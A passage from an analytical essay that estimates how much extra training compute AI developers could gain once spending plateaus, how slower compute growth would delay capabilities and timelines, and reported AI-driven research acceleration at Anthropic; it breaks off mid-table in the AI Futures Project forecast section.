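Circuits that multiply shorter numbers need less chip area, and shorter numbers move faster between memory and processor. An H100 works twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so switching to 8-bit equals 2.1 years of growth at the trend of 1.4-fold per year. On Nvidia's Rubin chips the ratio is 4.4, so switching would equal 4.4 years of growth. Some of that gain probably comes from giving 16-bit circuits less space. If so, a developer that stayed with 16-bit arithmetic would fall behind the trend.

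Many developers may not yet have switched from 16-bit to 8-bit training. Nesov now guesses that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models in 16-bit arithmetic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, studied models from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and only one, MiniMax-M2, was trained in 8-bit.

Going from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic could bring another 3.1-fold gain in peak speed on Nvidia's B300, worth 3.4 years. This gain is less certain because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Ibarra and colleagues note that models lose some quality even when developers use 4-bit arithmetic only to run them after training. There is little room to go below 4 bits.

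### Longer training runs

A developer can also train on the same chips for longer, but this has an economic limit. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) describes a developer that wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives it more time to train but means using slower chips and less advanced training methods.

1. Let g be the continuous yearly rate at which hardware and methods together improve.
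2. For a run of L years, starting a month later raises the value of each remaining month by a fraction g/12.
3. The delay also removes a month from a run of 12L months, a loss of 1/(12L).
4. The gain and loss balance when g = 1/L, so the best length is L = 1/g.

Epoch AI later updated the inputs to yearly improvements of 3x in methods and 1.35x in hardware. The natural logarithms of these rates add up to 1.40, so the optimal training run lasts 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2). If frontier runs keep lengthening on Epoch's trend, they will reach that length in May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029).

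Slower progress makes waiting less attractive and so lengthens the best run. The table keeps hardware progress at 1.35-fold a year.

| Yearly progress in methods | Best run length |
|---|---|
| 3× | 8.6 months |
| 2× | 12 months |
| 1.5× | 17 months |
| None | 40 months |

Flat budgets could lengthen training runs too. A developer that expects more money next year has a reason to delay starting a run, unless it can add new chips partway through. Using their original inputs, Sevilla and colleagues estimate run lengths of 6.5 months if the budget is growing but chips can't be added during the run, 10.2 months if they can, and about 14 months if the budget is flat.

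Developers may have already used much of the gain from longer runs, but how much is unclear. If runs reach 8.6 months in May 2027 and grow 1.4-fold a year, they last about 7.5 months in December 2026, which leaves only 0.4 years of further growth. But Nesov assumes three months for pretraining in 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's run took 90 to 165 days. Lengthening a run from three months to 8.6 would make it 2.9 times as long.

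Making a training run 2.9 times as long would raise its compute only 2.5-fold, because to finish on the same date the developer would have to start 5.6 months earlier, with chips that deliver 13% less compute per dollar. That increase equals 2.7 years of compute growth. The training methods would also be 5.6 months older, and after allowing for that, the longer run would be worth only 1.5 times as much as the short one.

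Practical problems also favour shorter runs. Sevilla and colleagues mention that hardware failures kept Meta from training its OPT model for more than a day or two at a time. They add that a developer renting a small part of a cloud company's capacity does best to wait and then use many chips briefly. The largest runs probably need too much of the available capacity for this to work.

### Moving compute into the largest run

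Most research and development compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that developers never release. Denain and Wu compared spending on the final training runs of released models with total spending on research and development compute.

| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
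| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

If OpenAI raised the share it devotes to final training runs to MiniMax's level, those runs could be 2.4 times as large, a gain of 2.5 years. But MiniMax may not be a good comparison for a leading developer, because it can learn from others which methods work and its share falls to about 12% when its video models are excluded. Matching Z.ai's share would gain only 0.7 years.

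These percentages measure spending. Training compute rises in proportion to spending on final runs if chip utilisation in those runs stays the same. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so moving money into final runs adds more operations to training than it removes from experiments.

OpenAI has recently given its flagship training run a smaller share of its research compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's research compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If GPT-5 had received the same share as GPT-4.5, its training run would have been at least 1.8 times as large, a gain equal to 1.7 years of growth after spending stops rising. Kaplan's figures suggest that Anthropic also has room for much larger runs. The potential gain from shifting compute to the flagship run has therefore grown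 during the boom.

Epoch AI expected reallocation to provide one or two extra years of fivefold annual growth. To achieve this, a developer whose total compute grows about 3.1-fold a year has to raise the share used for training 1.6-fold in one year or 2.6-fold in two. That is a gain of 1.4 to 2.9 years, similar to the gap between OpenAI and MiniMax.

Longer runs and reallocation overlap heavily. In Nesov's projection, pretraining uses a quarter to a third of a developer's chips for three months, or 6 to 8% of its yearly compute. Using those chips for pretraining for 8.6 months would raise this to 18 to 24%, and the extra compute would have to come from experiments or serving users. Running fewer experiments could slow progress in methods.

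### Better utilisation

GPT-4's training run used 34% of its chips' peak speed. Patel and colleagues give 30% as a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia chips. Raising utilisation to 50%, the top of the usual range, would add as much compute as 1.1 years of growth at the slower rate from GPT-4's level, or 1.5 years from 30%.

The practical limit is well below 100% of a chip's advertised speed. In tests designed to keep the circuits as busy as possible, Nvidia's H100 generation reached about 80% and Blackwell between 70 and 80%. According to Patel and colleagues, the chips cannot get enough power to sustain the clock rates used to calculate their advertised speeds.

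Reinforcement learning could also lower average utilisation, because generating many attempts at a task uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and chip-to-chip connections. They give 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning in one place and 1 to 10% in another.

If a developer moves from pretraining alone, at 35% utilisation, to splitting chip time equally between pretraining at 35% and reinforcement learning at 10%, average utilisation falls to 22.5%. This offsets 1.3 years of growth. Better software for reinforcement learning may then only recover the loss.

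### Reusing buildings and power connections

Chips wear out or become outdated much sooner than the data centres that house them. Patel and colleagues put the useful life of a chip cluster at four to five years, while data centre leases typically run for 15 years or more. A developer that puts new chips into an old data centre can spend more of its budget on hardware.

Take a developer that follows Nesov's plan and spends $200 billion every two years on 5 gigawatts, including $140 billion for hardware.

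1. In the next cycle, it refits the old site with new hardware for $140 billion.
2. The remaining $60 billion pays for another 1.5 gigawatts at the full price of $40 billion per gigawatt.
3. The developer now has 6.5 gigawatts of new hardware instead of 5, a 1.3-fold gain worth 0.8 years.
4. Each later cycle adds less. When the whole budget goes to hardware, it pays for 7.1 gigawatts, a 1.43-fold gain worth 1.1 years.

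This assumes that hardware costs the same per watt in every cycle and that old sites suit new equipment. Nesov expects reuse to become practical only once power and cooling requirements stop changing much.

Epoch AI similarly splits the cost per gigawatt of server power into $30 billion for hardware and $14 billion for everything else, which limits the gain to 1.47-fold, or 1.1 years. The saving is smaller if we spread each cost over the life of the asset. Epoch AI estimates that owners must recover 24% of a server's price each year but only 13% of a building's, including a return on the money invested. Buildings then account for a fifth of yearly capital costs, and saving this entire cost would be worth 0.7 years. Developers that rent may gain nothing, because their rent already spreads the cost of the building over many years.

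### Gains that the trend may already include

Nesov is wary of adding one-time gains to the 1.4-fold trend, because the trend probably consists largely of such gains, which different people notice at different times and then call one-time. The jump from the A100 to the H100, for example, came mostly from specialised circuits and numbers with fewer bits. Anyone who expects 1.4-fold growth to continue is already assuming that chip designers will find more such gains.

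romeo's forecast shows how easily double counting can happen. romeo also expects price-performance to grow 1.4-fold a year until 2045, but gets there by assuming that speed per unit of chip area grows 1.25-fold and chip area per dollar about 1.1-fold. The second rate combines manufacturing costs that fall about 5% a year with a single fourfold gain from Nvidia's shrinking margin. Without that gain, price-performance would grow only about 1.3-fold a year. romeo therefore needs the lower margin just to keep up with the trend, and adding it again would be a mistake.

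The risk of double-counting gains already in the price-performance trend is greatest for cheaper chips, and for number formats if the trend counts low-precision speed. Run length, reallocation, utilisation and building reuse do not affect a chip's peak speed per dollar, so the trend does not include them.

A one-time gain makes the slowdown look sharper if it comes before 2028 than if it comes later, even though compute in 2050 is the same either way. Nesov makes this point about chip margins. If developers get a one-time doubling before 2028, compute grows 4,000-fold between 2022 and 2028 instead of 2,000-fold, and repeating that growth at 1.4-fold a year takes 24.6 years instead of 22.6. If they get the doubling after 2028, repeating the 2,000-fold increase takes 20.5 years.

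### A cautious and a generous total

Nesov attributes 25% of data centre costs to Nvidia's margin, and the cautious case assumes that competition removes half of that. It also assumes that the share OpenAI devotes to final training runs rises to Z.ai's level, that utilisation rises by a tenth, and that developers already train in 8-bit arithmetic and gain nothing from reusing buildings.

In the generous case, hardware costs half as much and developers move from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. The largest run uses a third of a developer's chips for 8.6 months, instead of a quarter of them for three months. Utilisation rises from 34% to 50%, and the whole budget eventually goes to hardware.

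| Gain | Cautious | Years | Generous | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.14× | 0.4 | 2× | 2.1 |
| Number formats | none | 0 | 2× | 2.1 |
| Longer runs and reallocation | 1.28× | 0.7 | 3.3× | 3.6 |
| Utilisation | 1.1× | 0.3 | 1.47× | 1.1 |
| Reuse of sites | none | 0 | 1.43× | 1.1 |
| Total | 1.6× | 1.4 | 28× | about 10 |

The generous total is probably too high because it multiplies gains that interfere with one another. Shorter number formats raise peak speed more than memory speed, so utilisation is more likely to fall than rise. Without the utilisation gain, the total is just under nine years. Power could also run short, which would leave developers with little gain from cheaper chips. At half the price, $200 billion would buy more than 14 gigawatts of hardware, nearly three times what Nesov's plan provides for.

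If the 1.4-fold trend already includes cheaper chips and shorter number formats, the totals fall to 1 year in the cautious case and just under 6 in the generous one. But the generous case leaves out 4-bit training, which could add as much as 3.4 years if it worked well.

With all the gains in the table, the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 21 years in the cautious case and 13 in the generous one, instead of 22.6. If developers spread the gains evenly over the first ten years of a plateau, training compute would grow 1.47-fold a year during that decade in the cautious case and 1.95-fold in the generous one. Both rates are well below the 3.55-fold annual growth of Nesov's boom years.

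## How slower compute growth would affect AI capabilities

AI capabilities grow because developers train models with more compute and find better methods. A spending plateau slows the growth of compute directly. Its effect on methods is harder to predict, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which also need compute. Estimates of how much capability growth would slow depend mostly on how strongly progress in methods relies on compute for experiments.

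### A model that ties task length to compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes a very strong link between compute growth and AI capabilities. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a person. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that the time horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, equivalent to growing about 3.3-fold a year.

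1. Time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute (C) times an algorithmic multiplier (A). If methods become twice as good, a model performs as if its developer had used twice the compute.
2. Algorithmic progress depends on the compute that developers use for experiments (E). The equation comes from the economics of research: dA/dt ∝ A¹⁻ᵝ × Eᵏ. A higher k means that extra experiments bring more progress, and a higher β means that ideas get harder to find as methods improve.
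3. If E keeps growing at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at k/β times the growth rate of E.
4. If a developer gives training and experiments constant shares of its compute, both grow as fast as the total. Effective compute then grows in proportion to total research compute.

The result, with growth rates measured on a log scale, is:

growth in time horizon = constant × growth in research compute

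g(Y) = s × (1 + k/β) × g(C + E)

Here Y is time horizon and s is the percentage by which Y rises when effective compute rises 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and found that it had grown at a roughly constant rate since 2018. Time horizon also grew at a constant rate, so s must have been constant. If s stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon.

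OpenAI's compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so the constant in the first equation is close to 1. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, time horizon would also grow about 1.4-fold and would double every 25 months instead of every seven.

The proportionality comes from the assumption in step 2. The historical data cannot confirm that assumption, because compute and time horizon would both have grown at constant rates even if methods had improved threefold every year regardless of experiments.

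### The test on Llama and Qwen models

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether s is constant by comparing models that differ in compute but not in methods. They used two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. For most of the comparison they inferred time horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

If s is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give straight lines with the same slope. Fitting 30 data points with a single slope, but a separate starting level for each family and benchmark, gave an R-squared of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

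Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the smaller models had far more data for their size, and the sizes differed in how efficiently they used compute. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same prediction error. This raised R-squared to 0.949. They estimate s at about 0.45, which means ten times as much compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

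The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families. It supports the link between training compute and time horizon, but does not test whether algorithmic progress needs more experiments, which matters more for a plateau.

### The forecast from OpenAI's plans

Whitfill and colleagues applied the equation to OpenAI's spending plans to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025. Under these plans, compute growth stays close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. The forecast assumes that growth after 2030 continues at the 2029–2030 rate and that compute per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025.

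If compute growth slows when spending stops rising, AI systems would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80% reliability on one-month tasks seven years later than on the old trend, but 50% reliability on one-week tasks only about two years later.

Slower compute growth delays harder milestones more because a larger part of the progress they require comes after the slowdown. If compute growth drops from 3.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year, progress that used to take one year takes 3.5. A milestone expected one year after the slowdown on the old trend arrives 2.5 years late, and one expected three years after arrives 7.6 years late.

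OpenAI's plans do not include a spending plateau, so an actual plateau could cause longer delays. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is still tripling every year, so the slowdown has not started.

### Researchers, diminishing returns and scarce text

The basic model treats compute as the only input to research. Whitfill and colleagues also model a variant that includes human researchers, giving labour about two thirds of the weight and assuming that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. In that variant, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% in the basic model.

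Staff matter more in a deeper slowdown. If compute growth falls from 3.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year while hiring continues, 40% of the old growth in time horizon remains in the variant, compared with 28% in the basic model. But a company on a flat budget could not keep hiring at that pace for long. If hiring slows as much as compute does, the variant gives the same result as the basic model.

The model also gives a rough estimate of how much methods suffer when a developer moves compute from experiments to the largest training run, one of the one-time gains in the previous section. If a developer raises the share for final training from 10% to 20%, training compute doubles and experiments lose a ninth of their compute. With k/β at 0.95, the estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues use, methods eventually end up about 11% worse than they otherwise would. Effective compute therefore still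 rises 1.8-fold, compared with twofold if methods were unaffected.

Slower compute growth could delay AI capabilities much more if returns to compute diminish. The Llama and Qwen results level off slightly at the top, and a curve that allows for this fits better, with an R-squared of 0.972. In a forecast based on that curve, AI can complete one-week tasks at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two. The better fit is weak evidence of diminishing returns, since a more flexible curve nearly always fits better.

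A shortage of text is one reason to expect diminishing returns. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov calculates that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP could need 1,400 trillion tokens if it activates only one in 32 of its parameters for each token. The largest datasets disclosed by spring 2025 held 36 to 40 trillion. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, but they would have to repeat even a 100-trillion-token dataset 14 times, and Nesov doubts this would work well.

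That estimate assumes 240 tokens per active parameter. At 60, the ratio in Nesov's newer guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, the same run needs about 700 trillion tokens, or seven repetitions of the data. The shortage would then be less severe. Reinforcement learning also does not need that much natural text.

### How fast methods improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. Using time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues estimate a 3.5-fold annual fall, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37.

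*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The paper places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale, then uses three Llama families to estimate how much capability rises with compute alone. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year on this scale, and about 0.3 units of that would have come without any growth in training compute. The result depends heavily on the Llama family used, with Llama 2 alone giving a fourfold yearly reduction and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one. The full range is from 1 (no reduction) to 50.

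Two other estimates show how much the result depends on the definition of algorithmic progress. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6-fold progress a year when data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, based on the cheapest model to reach each level of capability. Developers of cheap models can learn from the outputs of larger ones, so this figure may partly reflect the compute used to train those larger models.

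| Estimate | Basis | Yearly reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks combined | 6× |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

Better methods account for 54% of capability growth, based on figures from Ho and colleagues. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed in April 2026 that the share was higher, perhaps 60 or 80%. A large share would soften the effect of a compute plateau only if methods kept improving without more compute, and Greenblatt says that progress in methods depends partly on compute for experiments.

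### Whether better methods need more compute

Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, so they assume that it does. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with old and new methods.

Most of the improvements tested reduced the compute needed for training by the same proportion at every scale, but together they reduced it less than tenfold. The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with transformers, the type behind today's language models, and this gain grew with scale. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the compute used in 2023, the gain from early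 transformers is 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data adds another 3.7-fold gain at that scale.

On a log scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. A developer whose compute had stayed small would have missed most of that gain.

Efficiency gains that depend on scale can also look like steady invention. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, transformers of a single design would appear to become 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, the apparent annual improvement would be about 12%.

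These results come from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated far beyond the sizes tested. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything else developed after 2023. It contradicts *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found scale-dependent gains to be negligible. That earlier result came from statistical fits to past models, and because later models also tended to use more compute, the effects of date and compute are hard to separate. Controlled experiments can vary them independently, so they are better evidence on this point despite their small scale.

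Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past progress favoured large runs and describe an extreme case:

capability = the smaller of (quality of methods, training compute) × training compute

Better methods improve AI capabilities only while there is enough compute to use them. If compute stopped growing, capabilities would eventually stop improving too, however good the methods became.

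Cunningham and colleagues also offer the more hopeful explanation that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stayed scarce for years, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do. There is some evidence that this can work. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Matching GPT-2 now takes very little compute.

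But scarce compute could also make new methods harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that helps mainly in large runs may look unremarkable in a small experiment.

Kaplan said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which suggests that capability can rise without much larger training runs. But Anthropic's total compute spending was growing fourfold a year, so rising capability may still require more compute overall.

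### How much growth would remain

The table compares three assumptions about methods. In each case, annual growth in compute for both training and experiments slows from 3.3-fold to 1.4-fold, and time horizon depends on effective compute in the way Whitfill and colleagues assume.

| How methods improve | Share of old growth that remains | Time for time horizon to double |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to experiment compute | 28% | 25 months |
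| With experiment compute and a staff growing 1.6-fold a year | 40% | 18 months |
| Sixfold a year regardless of compute | 71% | 10 months |

The last row is probably too optimistic. Developers achieved the sixfold gain while their compute for experiments was growing quickly, and nothing suggests that they could have done so without that growth. The first row does not account for researchers adapting to scarce compute, so it may be too pessimistic. No leading developer has worked with nearly flat compute for long enough to narrow the range. All three rows also leave out the possibility that AI systems speed up AI research.

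### Faster progress since 2024

Capability growth has already sped up once without a matching change in compute growth. Epoch AI fitted trends to the best scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks using the same method as Ho and colleagues. The best score rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and 15 points a year from then until December 2025. Epoch AI estimates that growth became 1.85 times as fast (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). Growth in METR's time horizons accelerated less, by 40%, in October 2024.

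The acceleration is probably real, but its size and date are uncertain. In repeated samples of the data, a trend with a break fitted better than a straight line 80 to 90% of the time, depending on the criterion. Epoch AI did not compare it with a smoothly accelerating curve. Ho and colleagues, who found a 1.95-fold acceleration in similar data, also tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, and it wrongly detected one 38% of the time.

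Training compute for the largest models did not start growing faster in 2024, and data from Whitfill and colleagues show that OpenAI's research compute grew at a steady rate. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration in AI capabilities roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning.

Time horizon growth sped up while compute growth stayed the same, which weakens the case that time horizon grows strictly in proportion to compute. The forecast also assumes a constant seven-month doubling time, which no longer describes the most recent models.

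The acceleration is weaker evidence that progress would continue on flat compute. Reasoning models use much more compute to answer each question, so developers partly replaced compute for training with compute for answering questions. The switch to reasoning models may also have been a one-time gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which adds about 0.39 units on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. A year and a half after the acceleration began, the best models were about 0.5 units above the old trend, so the switch could explain roughly three quarters of the acceleration.

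### The lag between compute and capability

A slowdown in compute growth would take years to show fully in capabilities. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032.

Part of the lag comes from learning to use new hardware. Developers need time to build software for much larger training runs, find enough data and fix failures, so they keep getting gains from existing chips after they stop buying many more. Methods also keep improving for a while, because researchers have not yet run all the experiments their current compute allows. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff altogether, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Companies that no longer had to expand constantly could put more effort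 into using what they had.

Whitfill and colleagues leave this lag out of their forecast. They argue that algorithmic progress adjusts to a new growth rate of compute within months, which is reasonable while compute grows quickly. In their research equation, if k is 1, the gap between the old and new rates of progress halves in about the time experiment compute takes to double, which is seven months at the old growth rate but 25 months if it grows 1.4-fold a year.

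According to the equation, a fall in compute growth from 3.3-fold to 1.4-fold would halve algorithmic progress after about a year and a half if k is 1, and after three years if k is 0.5. If compute stopped growing completely, algorithmic progress would halve after 10 months if k is 1, and after 20 months if k is 0.5. The commenter's guess of two to three years for a complete stop therefore implies that k is below 0.5, or that companies have more room to adapt.

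A lag between the slowdown in compute growth and the slowdown in time horizon growth would make a large difference to the forecast delays. If time horizon keeps growing at its old pace for one year after compute growth falls to 1.4-fold, every milestone beyond that year arrives about 2.5 years earlier than it would with no lag.

The lag would be shorter if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most algorithmic gains come from scale. Those gains would shrink as soon as each training run was only slightly larger than the last, even if researchers kept finding new methods at the old pace.

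## What a compute slowdown would mean for AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some threshold, often transformative AI, which would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. If reaching that threshold mainly takes more training compute, the chance of reaching it in a given year depends on how fast compute is growing. With a few years of very fast growth followed by a long period of slow growth, that chance would be fairly high in each of the fast years and much lower in each year after that.

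### This decade or much later

Nobody knows how much compute transformative AI needs. If a forecaster thinks each further order of magnitude is equally likely to be enough, the chance for a given year is proportional to the orders of magnitude added that year. The training systems Nesov describes gain 0.55 orders of magnitude a year until 2028 and 0.15 a year on a flat budget, so the yearly chance falls to a little over a quarter of its earlier level.

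Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised this argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which called artificial general intelligence by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He extrapolated from growth in compute and algorithmic progress, each adding about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, and from the gains of turning chatbots into agents. Under the heading "Racing through the OOMs: It's this decade or bust", the essay argues that spending cannot outgrow the economy for long and that the savings from specialised chips and shorter number formats run out. Algorithmic progress may slow too, because much of the world's technical talent will already work on AI by 2030.

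The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was less optimistic about the near term. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he argued that AI systems' inability to keep learning on the job was a huge bottleneck, and gave even odds that by 2032 they would learn as easily as people do. But he also thought that compute could not keep growing at this pace beyond the decade. Progress would then depend mostly on better algorithms, and the yearly chance of general intelligence would drop sharply.

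Aschenbrenner used the two-part forecast to argue that AI would probably arrive soon. Nesov added growth rates and a second shortage, that of natural text, and used the forecast to describe what happens if AI does not arrive soon. *Slowdown After 2028* concludes that if AI has not reached the crucial thresholds by about 2030, the wait could last decades. The argument does not establish which outcome is more likely.

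### An example with invented probabilities

The yearly chances in this table are made up. In each row, compute grows fast from 2027 to 2030, and the yearly chance then falls to 30% of its earlier value. The last two columns show the year in which the total chance reaches 50%.

| Yearly chance, 2027–2030 | Yearly chance after 2030 | Chance by end of 2030 | Even odds with the slowdown | Even odds without it |
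|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 76% | 2028 | 2028 |
| 10% | 3% | 34% | 2039 | 2033 |
| 3% | 0.9% | 11% | 2094 | 2049 |

In the middle row, the chance that transformative AI has not arrived after four years is 0.9⁴, or 66%. It takes nine more years at 3% a year to bring this down to 50%. If transformative AI has not arrived by 2031, a forecaster should give it a 26% chance of arriving in the following ten years, compared with 65% if compute had kept growing fast.

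The slowdown delays the median arrival date of transformative AI by 45 years in the bottom row but doesn't change it in the top row, where transformative AI probably arrives before the slowdown starts.

### Objections to the two-part forecast

Progress may depend less on compute than the example assumes. In Aschenbrenner's figures, algorithms contribute as much growth as compute. If compute growth fell from 0.5 to 0.15 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms kept contributing 0.5, total growth would fall from 1.0 to 0.65. The yearly chance in the middle row would then drop from 10% to 6.5% instead of 3%, and the cumulative chance would reach 50% around the end of 2034. Assuming that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate is probably too optimistic, because researchers need compute to test new ones.

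Capabilities also lag behind compute. If the higher yearly chance lasts two years longer than fast compute growth, the 50% mark again falls around the end of 2034.

The threshold could also lie just above the compute reached by the end of the fast period. The slowdown would cause a long delay only if that compute fell far short of the threshold. At 1.4-fold annual growth, a developer whose largest system is too small by a factor of two needs about two more years, and one whose system is too small by a factor of ten needs about seven. One-time gains such as longer training runs could shorten both waits.

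Another weakness is that the argument assumes progress must come from today's training methods. People learn from far less text than language models do, which means that much more efficient methods must be possible. Nesov makes this point in the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028* and says that after the current burst of growth "we are back to unknown unknowns". Someone could discover a better method in any year, and researchers would still have the chips from the boom to test it on. At 40% utilisation, Nesov's 2028 system could repeat GPT-4's training run in about an hour. But if funding fell, fewer people would be looking for such methods.

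A spending plateau would also be evidence that transformative AI is further away, even for a forecaster who thinks compute matters little. Budgets would most likely stop rising because AI had earned less than investors hoped, and AI that disappoints its buyers is probably further from transforming the economy. This evidence would be weaker if a credit crisis with other causes had stopped the growth in spending.

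### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The analysis so far assumes that people do most of the research. The slow period may never begin if AI systems can do most of it before spending stops rising.

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, working about as many hours as 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

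METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR's comparison period starts at about the time of the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024, so the speedup since October 2025 seems to be in addition to that one.

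METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Capability growth at one leading developer has therefore roughly doubled without a matching change in the size of its training runs.

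Outsiders can check only part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks. A forecast of growth on a flat budget would need that analysis most.

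### Cotra's reading

Ajeya Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress:

1. If training compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. If methods used to supply half of the growth, they must improve three times as fast, and if they supplied two thirds, 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.
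2. Cotra gives researchers' work and compute for experiments equal weight, so progress in methods grows with the square root of each. To make methods improve two to three times as fast with the same experiments, researchers must work four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, the necessary speed-up may be about tenfold.

A tenfold speed-up here means each researcher does ten days' work in one. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would get in each other's way. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly twelvefold speed-up in October 2026, which fits Cotra's estimate. But the figure comes from informal polls that employees answered with emoji reactions, and METR treats it as very loose evidence.

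### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, shortened its timelines within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

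They calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is 80% of a doubling on a log scale. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. They then used several methods to forecast the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
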